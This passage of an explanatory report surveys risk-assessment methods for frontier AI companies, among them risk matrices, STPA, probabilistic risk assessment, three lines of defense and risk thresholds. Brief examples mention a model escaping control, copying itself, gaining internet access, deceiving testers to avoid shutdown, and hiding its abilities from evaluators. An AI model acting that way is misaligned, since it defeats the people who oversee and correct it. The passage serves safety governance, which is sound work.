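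One approach is to score the sources of a catastrophe instead of the catastrophe itself. A company would break "terrorist attack with a novel pathogen" into the ways users might bypass each safeguard, and "takeover by misaligned AI" into the dangerous abilities and tendencies a model might develop. Companies can test for many of these. But a source has no obvious severity of its own. Bypassing a filter hurts nobody until someone acts on the output, so assessors must either give every source the severity of the final disaster or make up a lower one.

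The other is to replace likelihood with vulnerability, a weakness that leaves a system open to harm. Assessors rate it high, medium or low, mainly by whether controls exist and how well they work. They may also consider whether the threat is internal or external, whether it involves intent or negligence, and how fast it would unfold.

A bow tie diagram helps rate vulnerability. In one of Koessler and Schuett's examples, the central event is users getting around the limits on how many requests they may send to a model. The left side shows causes, including opening many accounts and stealing access keys, and the controls meant to block them, which are authentication checks and a cap on devices per key. The right side shows a consequence, that users collect enough output to train a rival model, and controls that could limit the damage, such as automatic alerts and account suspensions. Vulnerability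 is high if most of these controls are missing or easy to beat.

Vulnerability is a sensible substitute for likelihood because a company can inspect its own defenses more easily than it can forecast an attack. But if the company still scores its financial risks by likelihood, it can no longer compare them with its AI risks on one chart, and that comparison is one of the main attractions of the matrix.

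### Nobody in particular decides

To evaluate a risk, a company compares it with the amount of risk it is willing to take and able to bear. Koessler and Schuett assumed that the company had already set those limits, and left how to set them to later research. They insisted that assessment results must affect decisions, and asked companies to create "structures and processes" to ensure this. They observed that running an assessment may be easier and cheaper than acting on it. They also suggested that an internal audit team could check that assessment practices keep improving.

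The 2023 proposal's risk matrix has scoring tiers but no escalation tiers. The proposal does not specify which office should be informed of a high score. Its sample decision rule requires treatment of the worst risks but does not specify who may accept the remaining risk. Its closest equivalent to escalation is its advice on checklists, which could tell an employee to consult management or send the completed form to a governance team.

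### How the larger risk gets the lower score

Cox (2008) argued in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that the scores themselves can mislead. This can happen even in the simplest matrix, with one cut-off for likelihood, at 10%, and one for loss, at $1 billion. A risk below both is Low, a risk above both is High, and anything else is Medium. Expected loss is the likelihood multiplied by the size of the loss.

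| Risk | Chance | Loss | Expected loss | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| W | 9% | $0.9 billion | $81 million | Low |
| X | 11% | $0.1 billion | $11 million | Medium |
| Y | 9% | $500 billion | $45 billion | Medium |
| Z | 11% | $1.1 billion | $121 million | High |

W has more than seven times the expected loss of X but scores lower, because W falls just below both cut-offs while X is just above one of them. The ranking of Y below Z is a more serious problem for anyone concerned with catastrophes, because Y's expected loss is about 370 times that of Z.

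X and Y get the same score even though one is about 4,000 times larger than the other, a problem Cox called range compression. He found that a typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards.

Matrices do worst when likely events tend to be small and unlikely ones large. Suppose a company faces these five risks:

| Chance | Loss | Expected loss | Score |
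| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | $1.4 billion | $14 million | Medium |
| 3% | $1.2 billion | $36 million | Medium |
| 6% | $0.9 billion | $54 million | Low |
| 8% | $0.7 billion | $56 million | Low |
| 12% | $0.3 billion | $36 million | Medium |

Every risk rated Medium is smaller than every risk rated Low. A manager who uses the ratings to pick the larger of two such risks will be wrong every time, while a random choice would be right half the time. Cox called matrices "worse than useless" in such cases. The pattern is quite common, according to the blog Eight to Late (2009), and AI probably fits it, with frequent small harms and rare enormous ones.

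In *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, Krisper (2021) retold an example from Cox that uses revision C of the military standard. One tank spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Both leaks arguably count as Frequent, the top probability level. An ounce is Negligible, so the first leak scores medium. Ten pounds is Marginal or even Critical, so the second scores high. Yet the first leak loses 52.5 pounds of fuel a week, compared with ten for the second. The top probability level has no upper limit, so when both leaks fall into it, the matrix ranks them only by the size of a single spill.

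Assessors can also change a score by changing how they describe the risk. For example, a 12% chance that a cyberattack costs $1.2 billion is High on the simple matrix. If an assessor lists four separate routes for the attack at 3% each, each entry is Medium. If the assessor also lists the losses of banks and hospitals separately, at $0.6 billion each, there are eight Low entries, though the total expected loss is still $144 million.

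In *Safety Risk Matrices*, its guidance for defense projects, the UK Ministry of Defence calls this "accident splitting". Koessler and Schuett also saw the problem and advised companies to describe all risks at a similar level of detail. But their suggestion to score sources makes splitting harder to avoid, because breaking a catastrophe into sources is a form of splitting. Under a rule like the military's, eight Low scores would leave the decision with a program manager instead of a top official. The Ministry also warns that experts who know the matrix may drift, consciously or not, toward estimates that attract less management scrutiny.

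### Leveson's helicopter and ship

Cox's criticisms apply even when the estimates are perfect. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT who helped develop STPA, thinks the estimates are the bigger problem. In *Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA* (2019), she compared official risk assessments of a Black Hawk helicopter and a naval vessel with STPA analyses.

STPA starts from the idea that accidents can happen when every part works as designed, because the parts interact badly. Koessler and Schuett sketched how an AI company might use it before training a new model:

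1. Define the system and the loss to avoid. Here the system is the model, the hardware and software that train it, and the staff. The loss is that the model escapes human control.
2. List the hazards that could lead to the loss, such as the model copying itself or gaining internet access.
3. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what can act on the model and what feedback they get. Engineers can shut the model down, for instance, and tests during training tell them when they should.
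4. Find unsafe control actions, including actions that someone fails to take, takes at the wrong time or stops too soon.
5. Ask what could cause each one. Engineers might fail to shut the model down because it has deceived the people testing it.

The official Black Hawk assessment rated the loss of displayed flight information as catastrophic but improbable, giving credit for backup hardware and rigorous software development. Leveson objected that backups do not protect against software faults, and that almost all accidents involving software come from flawed requirements. A team can write excellent code for the wrong specification. STPA found realistic and fairly likely ways for all the failures rated improbable to occur.

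She reports that the Navy ship's operators relied on the official assessment and ignored the STPA results. Within two months of entering service, the ship collided with a nuclear submarine in what sounded to her like one of the scenarios STPA had identified.

This is thin evidence. Leveson called it anecdotal, and she was comparing her own method with a rival. She knew of no scientific evaluation of whether the matrix is accurate, and Koessler and Schuett noted that experts still dispute whether STPA is more useful than older techniques. But her objection to scoring failures one at a time is convincing without the anecdotes. Losing the altitude reading, the heading or the radio may each be survivable, so each gets a low score, but a crew that loses all three in fog may crash. An AI company that scores each bypassed safeguard separately would likewise underestimate the risk of several being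 bypassed together.

Leveson would keep the matrix but change what goes into it. Assessors would score hazards, such as loss of control of the aircraft, instead of component failures. They would replace likelihood with the strength of the controls available, for example on this scale:

1. Designers can eliminate the cause.
2. The design can make the cause rarer or keep it under control.
3. The design or operating procedures can detect the cause and limit the damage.
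4. Only training and procedures can help.

The scale closely follows the military's order of preference for safeguards and is a more definite version of Koessler and Schuett's vulnerability rating. Training a model on machines with no network connection would rank near the top, and telling staff not to connect the model to a network would rank at the bottom. Leveson conceded that the method assumes stronger controls make accidents less likely, but considered this assumption better than inventing probabilities. An MIT thesis that she supervised, *A System Theoretic Approach to Risk Analysis* (2021), turned the idea into a proposed replacement for the matrix in MIL-STD-882E.

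Her argument also counts against the military's separate matrix for software, because she saw no scientific basis for managing software risk by assigning levels of rigor to the software's development.

### What the defenders say

Defenders reply that a matrix helps people sort and discuss risks, and that nobody should use it to measure them. Talbot (2018), a risk practitioner, values the discussion that a matrix prompts, sometimes more than the rating. He reads Cox's conclusion as a call for caution rather than a condemnation of matrices.

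The UK Ministry of Defence similarly recommends the matrix as a coarse early sift that draws attention to the most significant issues and is easy for non-specialists to understand. But it warns that risks within one cell can differ by a factor of 100 if each band is ten times wider than the last. It adds that matrices do not show absolute or total risk, and that a project should not use one as its only technique for complex or high-consequence issues. Every catastrophe on Koessler and Schuett's list fits that description.

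The arithmetic partly supports the defenders. Cox proposed a minimum standard, weak consistency, which requires every risk in the top band to be larger than every risk in the bottom band. The simple matrix above meets this standard because a High risk has an expected loss of at least $100 million and a Low risk always has a smaller one, so every reversal involves a Medium risk.

That is good enough for a chart in a workshop, but less reassuring when the score determines who makes the decision, a use that the UK Ministry of Defence also recommends. A risk that scores too low may never reach an executive, which is worse than wasting some of an executive's time on a risk that scores too high. A company that escalates by score should therefore set its bands to err toward escalation. Koessler and Schuett's extra weight on consequence does this for the worst outcomes, and it would have placed risk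 Y above risk Z.

### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

Krisper would abandon matrices. Assessors would estimate a range for each factor, run thousands of simulations, and compare the resulting chance of each size of loss with what the organization will tolerate. AI companies lack the data for much of this. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposed a method between matrices and simulation, with numerical bands that assessors fill in by structured judgment.

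Probabilistic risk assessment became prominent during the Apollo program. In a nuclear plant, engineers trace the sequences of events that could damage the reactor core and estimate the probability of each. The AI version is a spreadsheet workbook, which was in early user testing when the paper appeared. Assessors review a model's abilities, specialist knowledge, tools and access, and the parts of society it could affect. For each, they write scenarios that lead step by step from the model to a harm. They must consider harms from things the model does well, such as planning a cyberattack, as well as harms from its mistakes.

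They then place each harm on a scale of six severity levels. The paper defines these levels for deaths, money, jobs, the environment and several other kinds of damage.

| Severity level | Deaths, at least | One of the paper's examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 Marginal but non-trivial | 1 | A bad multi-car crash |
| 2 Tragic | 20 | A plane crash |
| 3 Severe | 700 | The September 11 attacks |
| 4 Devastating | 40,000 | The Iraq War |
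| 5 Extreme | 3.5 million | The Second World War |
| 6 Globally catastrophic | 500 million | A third world war |

The death tolls are rounded products of successive Fibonacci numbers (21, 21 × 34, 21 × 34 × 55, and so on), so each step is larger than the last. Unlike the military's scale, this one distinguishes one death from a thousand and a thousand from a billion.

For likelihood, assessors estimate each step of the scenario and combine the results. In the paper's simplified formula:

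P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

Evidence from other tests can inform a step. If testers got past a safety filter in 30% of attempts, for example, assessors would take that into account when estimating how often attackers would succeed. The final probability covers a stated period, such as one or five years, and falls into one of nine likelihood levels. The workbook then looks up a risk level from 0 to 9:

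| Likelihood level | Probability | Sev. 1 | Sev. 2 | Sev. 3 | Sev. 4 | Sev. 5 | Sev. 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 1 in 10 or more | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| 7 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| 6 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| 5 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
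| 3 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| 2 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 0 | Below 1 in 1 trillion | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose assessors estimate a 50% chance that a model has a dangerous ability, a 4% chance that someone misuses it, and a 0.2% chance that the misuse kills at least 40,000 people. (These figures are invented.) The product is 1 in 25,000, which is likelihood level 4. Combined with severity level 4, this gives a risk level of 4. If a new test leads the assessors to raise the last figure to 2%, the product rises to 1 in 2,500 and the risk level to 5.

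The proposal still uses a matrix, so it has the problems Cox identified. A 0.9% chance of 500 million deaths scores 8, but an 11% chance of 3.5 million deaths scores 9, even though expected deaths are 4.5 million in the first case and 385,000 in the second. The cells are also much wider than the UK Ministry of Defence's, which span a factor of 100. Within a single cell of the severity 5 column, expected deaths can differ by a factor of about 1,400. The likelihood scale also has no level for odds between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a trillion.

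When assessors on a team disagree, they compare their reasoning and estimate again. If they still disagree, the workbook uses the highest estimate. It also reports the highest risk level among the scenarios in each group, so that many mild scenarios cannot dilute a severe one. But because it doesn't add the risks together, splitting a scenario into narrower ones can still lower the group's score. For example, one scenario with a 0.5% chance of 40,000 deaths scores 6, but if it is split into ten routes to the same disaster with a 0.05% chance each, every route scores 5, and so does the group. A careful reader could notice this in a second output, which counts the scenarios in each cell.

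Leveson had already dismissed probabilistic risk assessment, the method Wisakanto and colleagues build on, writing that the few scientific evaluations of it had produced poor results. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, adds that the assumptions the method's standard form makes about the causes of accidents are no longer complete. Wisakanto and colleagues partly answer these objections. They accept that a model does not break down into parts with known failure rates, they include harms that occur when nothing fails, and they ask how a model's abilities might combine. But they cannot supply the missing data. They acknowledge that estimates for unprecedented events will be imprecise and may not be perfectly reproducible, and that people struggle to tell one very low probability from another.

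Wisakanto and colleagues add to the 2023 proposal by requiring assessors to record the evidence, assumptions and reasoning behind each score, as well as the safeguards they assumed, so that critics can challenge a particular step. The scores are meant to inform decisions alongside acceptance criteria that the organization sets separately, such as a maximum probability of a given harm. Wisakanto and colleagues want each organization to name someone responsible for launching the next assessment, but they do not say who may accept a risk at level 9.

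## Three lines of defense and board risk committees

Koessler and Schuett's matrix proposal left open who in an AI company should manage a risk, who should check that work and who should be told about a bad score. Jonas Schuett had addressed these questions separately in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023), which adapted a scheme that most banks use to divide up risk management. He first posted the paper in December 2022. *AI & Society* accepted it in October 2023 and included it in a 2025 issue.

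The first line is the people who make and sell the product, and who are responsible for its risks. The second line is specialists who advise the first line, monitor it and challenge its judgments. The third line is internal audit, a team outside management's control that tells the board whether the other two lines are doing their jobs.

### Where the scheme comes from

Nobody has established who invented the three lines of defense model. The Actuaries Institute's *The Three Lines of Defence* suggests that the idea probably began in the military and then spread to sport, where an attacker must get past successive rows of players. Even if that is right, the model takes only an image from the military. It has no known connection to MIL-STD-882E, and Schuett took it from corporate governance.

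The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, suggested something similar to the three lines of defense in 1999. The first explicit mention of the three lines was probably in 2003, in either a report by the UK's Financial Services Authority or a paper by Roman Kräussl. The scheme spread quickly after the financial crisis of 2007–2008, and the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) published the best-known version in 2013. Schuett cites a 2015 survey in which 75% of internal auditors familiar with the scheme said their organization followed it. In a 2021 survey of chief audit executives in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, the figure was 88% overall and 96% among financial institutions.

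In 2023 he found no public sign that the big technology companies or the smaller AI labs had adopted the three lines of defense model, although the big companies did have internal audit teams.

### Who does what

| Line | Teams at an AI company | Main work | Reports to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | Research and product teams, up to the chief scientific officer and chief technology officer | Identify, estimate and reduce risks; comply with the law | The board, on results and the overall level of risk |
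| Second | Risk management, legal and compliance, under a chief risk officer and a chief compliance officer | Supply expertise, draft policies, train staff, monitor and challenge the first line | The chief executive and the board's risk committee, through the chief risk officer |
| Third | Internal audit, under a chief audit executive | Assess the first two lines through interviews, meetings, document reviews and commissioned audits | The board's audit committee |

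Responsibility in the first line rises from the leader of a research project or product, through middle managers, to the executive in charge of research or products. Schuett advises against splitting this responsibility between executives, because that can dilute it. The first line also scores risks. It may use risk matrices, and its reports to the board will typically include them.

The chief executive heads management and receives reports from the chief risk officer. Schuett says little else about the chief executive's role. The board oversees management and can replace the chief executive, block a partnership or change how the company governs risk. Its risk committee receives reports on how large the risks are, and its audit committee on how reliable that information is.

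For the second line, Schuett would expand the risk teams that big technology companies already have, which mostly deal with threats to the business such as lawsuits. A smaller lab would have to set up a team or give the work to existing staff. Many AI companies also have technical safety, ethics or policy teams that look like a natural choice, but Schuett would avoid using them as the second line because they rarely see themselves as responsible for risk management.

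### Schuett's reasons and the evidence for them

Schuett's first argument for the scheme is that it could reveal risks that nobody is managing. Two teams may each assume that the other is handling a problem, or a diffuse risk may be nobody's responsibility. He cites serious incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of failures, but admits that there is no public data on how many resulted from such gaps.

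The second reason, which he considers one of the strongest, is that some safeguards look sound but don't work in practice. A company might rely on a single list of risks, or fail to anticipate the theft of an unreleased model. Auditors whose job is to look for such weaknesses should find some that others miss.

His third reason is that the board's non-executive directors depend on executives for information about the executives' own performance. These directors, who make up most of an audit committee, work part-time and have no management job at the company. Outside auditors can help, but they may lack context, and companies may not show them sensitive research.

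Schuett admits that this case is mostly theoretical. He found no high-quality study of whether the three lines reduce risk. There is some evidence for internal audit on its own. For example, a survey of 37 audit chiefs at multinational companies in Germany found that managers of audited units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of unaudited ones. But managers' perceptions are a weak substitute for accident counts. Schuett also warns that findings from other industries may not carry over to AI companies, which do more research and whose products have broader risks.

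### One test result on its way to the board

In a hypothetical example, a company plans to release a model in three weeks. In a late test, volunteers without laboratory training try to plan a difficult step in making a biological weapon. Of the 20 volunteers who use the model, 12 produce a workable plan, compared with 3 of the 20 who have only a search engine.

The tester works in the product team, so the result first reaches the product manager, whom Schuett makes responsible for dealing with the risk. The manager might add a filter, order more tests or decide that 20 volunteers are too few to matter. Schuett expects the first line to keep superiors informed, but doesn't set a risk score at which the manager must tell someone outside the team by a certain date.

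The risk team may learn of the result when the manager asks for help or through its own monitoring. Schuett suggests that the team track figures such as the number of risks identified, the number of incidents and the share of staff trained, but none of these would draw attention to one alarming test. If the risk team sees the result and thinks the filter is weak, it can challenge the manager, but Schuett gives it no power to stop the release. He counts lawyers as second line only if they advise and do not decide, and by the same logic the risk team could only advise.

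The chief risk officer can take the matter to the chief executive and the risk committee. The reporting line is fixed, but the officer decides whether to call them that evening or include the result in the next regular report. The chief technology officer, whose division wants to launch, remains ultimately responsible for the risk. Schuett sets out no procedure for resolving a disagreement between the two officers, but the chief executive would presumably settle it.

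If the result does reach the risk committee, the board could insist on a delay. But Schuett does not require board approval for any release or say how much risk the board should refuse. He specifies the reporting lines, but no test result or risk level at which anyone must use them. A company would have to get that requirement from another document, such as a frontier safety framework under which this test result stops the launch.

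### The separate case for internal audit

The product manager might also hide the result. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) proposes that internal auditors serve as a trusted contact for whistleblowers. An engineer whose boss threatened to fire her for speaking up could go to the auditors, who could take the case to the board. Schuett acknowledges that this is not a typical job for internal audit.

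Its usual job is to check whether the company's methods work. Schuett gives four reasons why tests of a model might mislead:

- The company may never test for some dangerous abilities.
- Results in a laboratory may not predict behavior in the real world.
- The people who test a model are often those who built it and want to release it.
- A model may hide its abilities or intentions from the testers.

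Auditors could check whether staff follow the company's safety framework. They could also review how the company chooses its tests, sit in on discussions of the results and challenge convenient readings of them. A pause would be very expensive, which gives the people involved a strong incentive to conclude that their safeguards are adequate.

Schuett uses OpenAI's board as an example of an ill-informed one. In November 2023 the directors fired chief executive Sam Altman, reportedly because they felt he had withheld important information. Altman returned, and board members resigned. Schuett doubts that anyone can say whether internal audit would have changed the outcome.

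He admits that audits slow companies down, that senior managers find informal ways to influence auditors, and that few people understand both auditing and AI. To illustrate the delay, he considers the six months OpenAI spent on safety work before releasing GPT-4. He argues that auditors would probably have found flaws in the methods and, "depending on the severity of these flaws", would presumably have told the board, which might have delayed the release by weeks or months. This is the closest he comes to specifying when auditors should escalate a problem to the board, and he doesn't provide a scale for severity.

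Schuett left the practical details to later research. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) addresses several of them, including what auditors should cover beyond tests of individual models, how much technical access they need, whether to employ them or bring them in from outside, and how often they should report.

### The 2023 survey of experts

The survey that Koessler and Schuett cited in support of early risk assessments also covered these roles. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues invited 92 experts to rate their agreement with 50 statements about what AGI labs should do. Between 26 April and 8 May 2023, 51 of them replied, about half of whom worked at such labs. They answered on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" (-2) to "strongly agree" (2), or chose "I don't know". Some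 statements were optional, so the number of answers varies by statement.

| AGI labs should have | Agree | Disagree | Don't know | Average score | Answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A board risk committee | 81.1% | 5.4% | 10.8% | 1.39 | 37 |
| A chief risk officer | 78.9% | 2.6% | 10.5% | 1.38 | 38 |
| An internal audit team | 86.3% | 5.9% | 0% | 1.29 | 51 |

Among respondents who gave an opinion, 91% supported a risk committee, 88% a chief risk officer and 86% internal audit. Internal audit ranks first when "I don't know" answers are included, but only because nobody gave that answer about it. With so few respondents, these differences are too small to mean much.

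Agreement was generally high in this survey, averaging 85.2% across all 50 statements, which Schuett and colleagues attribute partly to abstract wording. Respondents endorsed "a permanent committee within the board of directors" that oversees risk management, but the statement included no details about what the committee could veto or which risks must reach it. A more specific proposal might have drawn less agreement.

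Schuett and colleagues also chose whom to invite to the survey, and suspect that they favored people they knew. Of the 33 respondents who agreed to be named, 11 worked at Google DeepMind. The researchers suggest that future surveys include safety engineers and people from aviation and nuclear power, who would have more experience of how such arrangements fail.

Of the 38 people who responded to another statement, 84.2% agreed that at least two people should make critical decisions about developing and releasing models. This is closer to the military rule, but unlike the users' representative in that rule, the second person would not have to speak for those at risk.

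### What happened in the banks

Banking is the best available test of the three lines because banks have used them longest. The UK Parliament set up the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards after traders manipulated Libor, a benchmark interest rate. By then taxpayers had rescued several banks, at a cash cost that peaked at £133 billion. The commission's report, *Changing banking for good* (2013), found that the three lines had not prevented failures of control, partly because the lines were blurred. Compliance staff who helped develop a product could find it harder to judge it independently later, and their involvement made it easier for the front line to treat risk as somebody else's job.

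An AI company could easily repeat this mistake. Safety researchers who help to train a model may later have to judge whether it is safe to release, and their colleagues may assume that safety is the researchers' responsibility.

The Commission also found that the front line, which brought in the revenue, had higher status than the staff who were supposed to check it. *The “four lines of defence model” for financial institutions* (Arndorfer and Minto, 2015) identified similar weaknesses. In Schuett's summary, second-line staff were often too close to the people seeking profits and lacked the skills to challenge them. Interviewees in the magazine Enterprise Risk (2020) described a knowledge gap between the two lines, and some observed that first-line staff did not think of themselves as a line of defense. The knowledge gap may be wider at an AI company, where few people outside the research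 teams understand a new model well.

The most serious criticism of the three lines of defense is that they can give false assurance. A board that sees three layers of control may ask fewer questions than one that knows it has none. The Commission wrote that the scheme "appears to have promoted a wholly misplaced sense of security", in a passage quoted in Rhizome's *Who's on first, what's on second, who's covering third?* (2019).

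These findings come from an inquiry that did not compare banks with and without the scheme. The 2008 crisis is also an imperfect test of the scheme, because many risk managers first heard of the three lines afterwards. The scheme has since been adopted more widely, but *The Three Lines of Defence* (Salimbeni, 2025) notes that many organizations still have failures of risk management, even though regulators around the world expect companies to use it.

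Defenders of the three lines model mostly blame its failures on the way banks applied it. Daisley, McGuire and colleagues argue in *Whose line is it anyway?* that the model is sound and that half-hearted adoption produces poor results. The UK's Chartered Institute of Internal Auditors agreed with the Commission that accountability had been blurred, and welcomed its call for a stronger audit role. A risk manager at a large US bank, quoted in the trade article *The three lines of defence*, estimated that the model was about 80% mature, up from 30% three or four years earlier.

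Some of these defenders have a stake in the answer, since consultants sell advice on risk management and auditors gain influence from it. Their argument is hard to disprove, because anyone can attribute a failure to poor implementation. Even if they are right, an AI company should not expect to succeed quickly where banks with large risk departments and close supervision have struggled. FMSB's *3 Lines Model and Risk Register* (2023), a review by a standards body for financial markets, says problems recurred so often that people periodically judged the scheme badly designed, badly implemented or both.

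### Attempts to repair the scheme

Arndorfer and Minto proposed a fourth line of external auditors and government supervisors, who would work closely with internal auditors. They warned that poor communication among these groups could cause new problems. AI companies would also need a supervisor with powers comparable to a bank regulator's.

The IIA revised its version in 2020, dropping "defense" from the name. The *Three Lines Model* sets out what the board, management and internal audit each do, who answers to whom, and where management and auditors should coordinate. Schuett mainly uses this version. The second line is still part of management, so a chief risk officer may have to challenge the executives who control the officer's pay and career.

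The Commission had addressed that problem in 2013 by recommending that no bank be able to dismiss or punish its chief risk officer without the non-executive directors' agreement. It also recommended making the chair of the risk committee personally responsible for protecting the officer's independence.

It also wanted banks to assign every key responsibility to a named senior person, who would remain accountable even after delegating the work or deciding as part of a group. Top bankers had escaped blame by claiming ignorance or "hiding behind collective decision-making". Parliament later enacted a senior managers regime to create more direct accountability, as the chair of the Treasury Committee noted at a hearing. Of the banking reforms, this regime is the most like the military's rule, because an identifiable person has to answer for the decision.

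### Is a board risk committee worth having?

The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards recommended that every bank have a separate board risk committee. A full board also has to deal with strategy, pay and accounts, while a committee can spend its time on risk. The committee also gives the chief risk officer a way to reach board members that the chief executive cannot easily block. For an AI company, this could matter most in the weeks before a release, when executives have the strongest reasons to play down a bad result.

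The case against board risk committees is that they may add little oversight. The Commission found that non-executive directors at banks had lacked the capacity or incentive to challenge executives. It therefore wanted each risk committee's chair to know the industry and have the strength of character to stand up to management. Few people outside AI companies know frontier models that well, and those who do may have financial or personal ties to the companies.

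Directors may also give more weight to shareholders' losses than to the public's. The Commission asked the government to consult on changing company law so that bank directors would put financial safety ahead of shareholders' interests. A risk committee at an ordinary AI company could serve shareholders well and still accept a risk that falls mostly on the public. Some AI companies have unusual boards meant to reduce this conflict.

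On balance, a board risk committee is worth having if the company gives it early access to test results, a protected chief risk officer and the power to delay a release. Without these, it could give the same false comfort that the Commission found in banks.

### Compared with the military rule

A military program manager must refer a 1C hazard to the component acquisition executive, even if it seems minor. Under Schuett's scheme, by contrast, a product manager or chief risk officer has to judge whether to escalate a finding, and may be under pressure not to.

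Schuett's scheme is better at checking the score itself. A second line would challenge the ratings given by an engineer who works for the program manager, and auditors could later examine whether those ratings tended to fall just below the level that required a senior signature.

| Element of the military model | What Schuett's three lines supply |
| --- | --- |
| Severity scale | None; the first line may choose one |
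| Probability scale | None; the first line may choose one |
| Fixed matrix | None; matrices are one suggested tool |
| Named authority that rises with risk | Partly: named offices at each level, but no risk level tied to any of them |
| Acceptance before people are exposed | None; nobody has to sign before a release |
| Record of initial and residual risk | Partly: risk registers and reports, but no required scores from before and after safeguards |
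| Concurrence by the users' representative | None; the second and third lines work for the company |

Schuett comes closest to the last element with an independent ethics board, which could share the third line's work and might include members from universities and civil society. The ethics board could report its concerns to the directors, but the company would not need its agreement.

Some later tools for judging AI companies include similar roles. SaferAI includes risk governance in its ratings of the companies, and the European Union's Code of Practice asks them to assign responsibility for risk.

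A company could combine the two systems. In the example of the biological weapon test, it might adopt a rule that any credible route to mass deaths goes to the board within two days, and that the launch is on hold until the board approves it. The product team would propose the score, and the risk team could raise it but not lower it. Internal audit would check each year whether any results that should have gone to the board did not reach it.

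## Risk thresholds and risk tiers based on expected harm

Schuett's three lines of defense set out who manages a risk and who checks that work, but not how much risk a company may take. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) took up that question in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. They observed that AI companies had begun to publish limits on their models' capabilities, but had no clear limits on the likelihood and severity of the harm they would accept. A company might release a model that increases the risk of someone acquiring a biological weapon with the model's help by 0.01%, without having decided that this increase is tolerable.

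### What each threshold measures

| Threshold | What it limits | Example | Recommended use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compute threshold | The computation that goes into training a model | 10²⁵ operations, in the EU AI Act | A first filter that picks out models for closer scrutiny |
| Capability threshold | What the model can do | The model can give instructions for acquiring a biological weapon | The main trigger for more safeguards or a pause |
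| Risk threshold | The likelihood and severity of harm | The model may not raise the chance that cybercriminals cause a given loss by more than a set number of percentage points | A basis for setting capability thresholds, and one input to release decisions |

Computation is easy to measure but a poor guide to harm. A model's capabilities are a better guide, though harm also depends on attackers, access and defenses. Koessler and colleagues found that companies mostly asked whether a capability could lead to disaster, and seldom asked how likely that was. Capability thresholds set this way can be too strict, because other obstacles may prevent the harm.

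Older industries set limits directly on risk. In US aviation, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should occur less than once in a billion flight hours. The UK's nuclear regulator considers a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Many industries use a pair of limits like this. When a risk falls between the two limits, the operator must make it "as low as reasonably practicable", a principle that OpenAI's Codex team also borrowed.

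A risk threshold needs to specify which risks it covers and over what period. US regulators once limited expected casualties from each of three rocket launch hazards to 30 per million launches. They now limit the three combined to 100 per million, which is about the same total. An AI company that applied one limit separately to each of thirty scenarios would allow far more total risk than if it applied that limit to all of them combined. Splitting an accident into several scenarios in a risk matrix creates the same problem. A twelve-month period suits a company's planning cycle, but would miss a biological weapon that takes three years to build.

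### From a limit on risk to a limit on ability

Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies make most decisions with capability thresholds, and use risk thresholds to set them:

1. Choose the risk threshold.
2. Build a risk model, which maps the pathways from a model's abilities to harm.
3. Find the level of ability at which the estimated risk would pass the threshold, and the safeguards that would keep the risk below it.

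Suppose a regulator decides that an AI model may raise the yearly chance of a biological attack with at least 1,000 deaths by no more than 0.1 percentage points. (All the figures in this example are invented.) Analysts estimate that ten groups a year attempt such an attack, and that each has a 0.02% chance of success without AI. The limit then allows each group's chance to rise by 0.01 percentage points, from 0.02% to 0.03%. The capability threshold is therefore the level of ability that would raise a group's chance of success by half.

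If safeguards stop nine of the ten groups from getting any help, the model can raise the remaining group's chance of success by 0.1 percentage points, from 0.02% to 0.12%. The company could then release a model that makes an attacker six times as likely to succeed, as long as the safeguards hold.

The answer also depends on the number of groups, which the company cannot learn by testing its model. Without safeguards, the limit allows an increase of 0.05 points per group if there are two groups, but 0.002 points if there are fifty. Neither companies nor governments can make the estimate well alone, because companies know what their models can do but governments hold most of the intelligence on such groups.

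### More principled, harder to apply

Koessler and colleagues prefer risk thresholds in principle because these concern harm to society rather than a proxy for it. Risk thresholds also put different dangers in the same units, such as expected deaths or dollars, so a company can hold them to the same standard. A company that sets capability thresholds by intuition may tolerate a hundred times more risk from cyberattacks than from biological weapons without noticing. Fixing a risk threshold in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide after seeing the results that the risk was acceptable, and it leaves engineers free to find cheaper or better safeguards.

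The main objection to risk thresholds, as with matrices, is that nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably. A numerical limit also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates or make their own. A company could also have different assessors evaluate each step of a biological attack, such as planning it, acquiring the agent and releasing it, so that no single assessor can control the overall estimate.

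"Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI" concludes that risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them until risk estimates improve. It would let a company keep a capability threshold that its estimates suggest is too lax if the capability brings substantial benefits or the company has good reasons to distrust the estimates. The paper's caution about estimates weakens this proposal, because a company that wants to launch soon can usually find reasons to distrust them.

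### The Oxford memo's four bands

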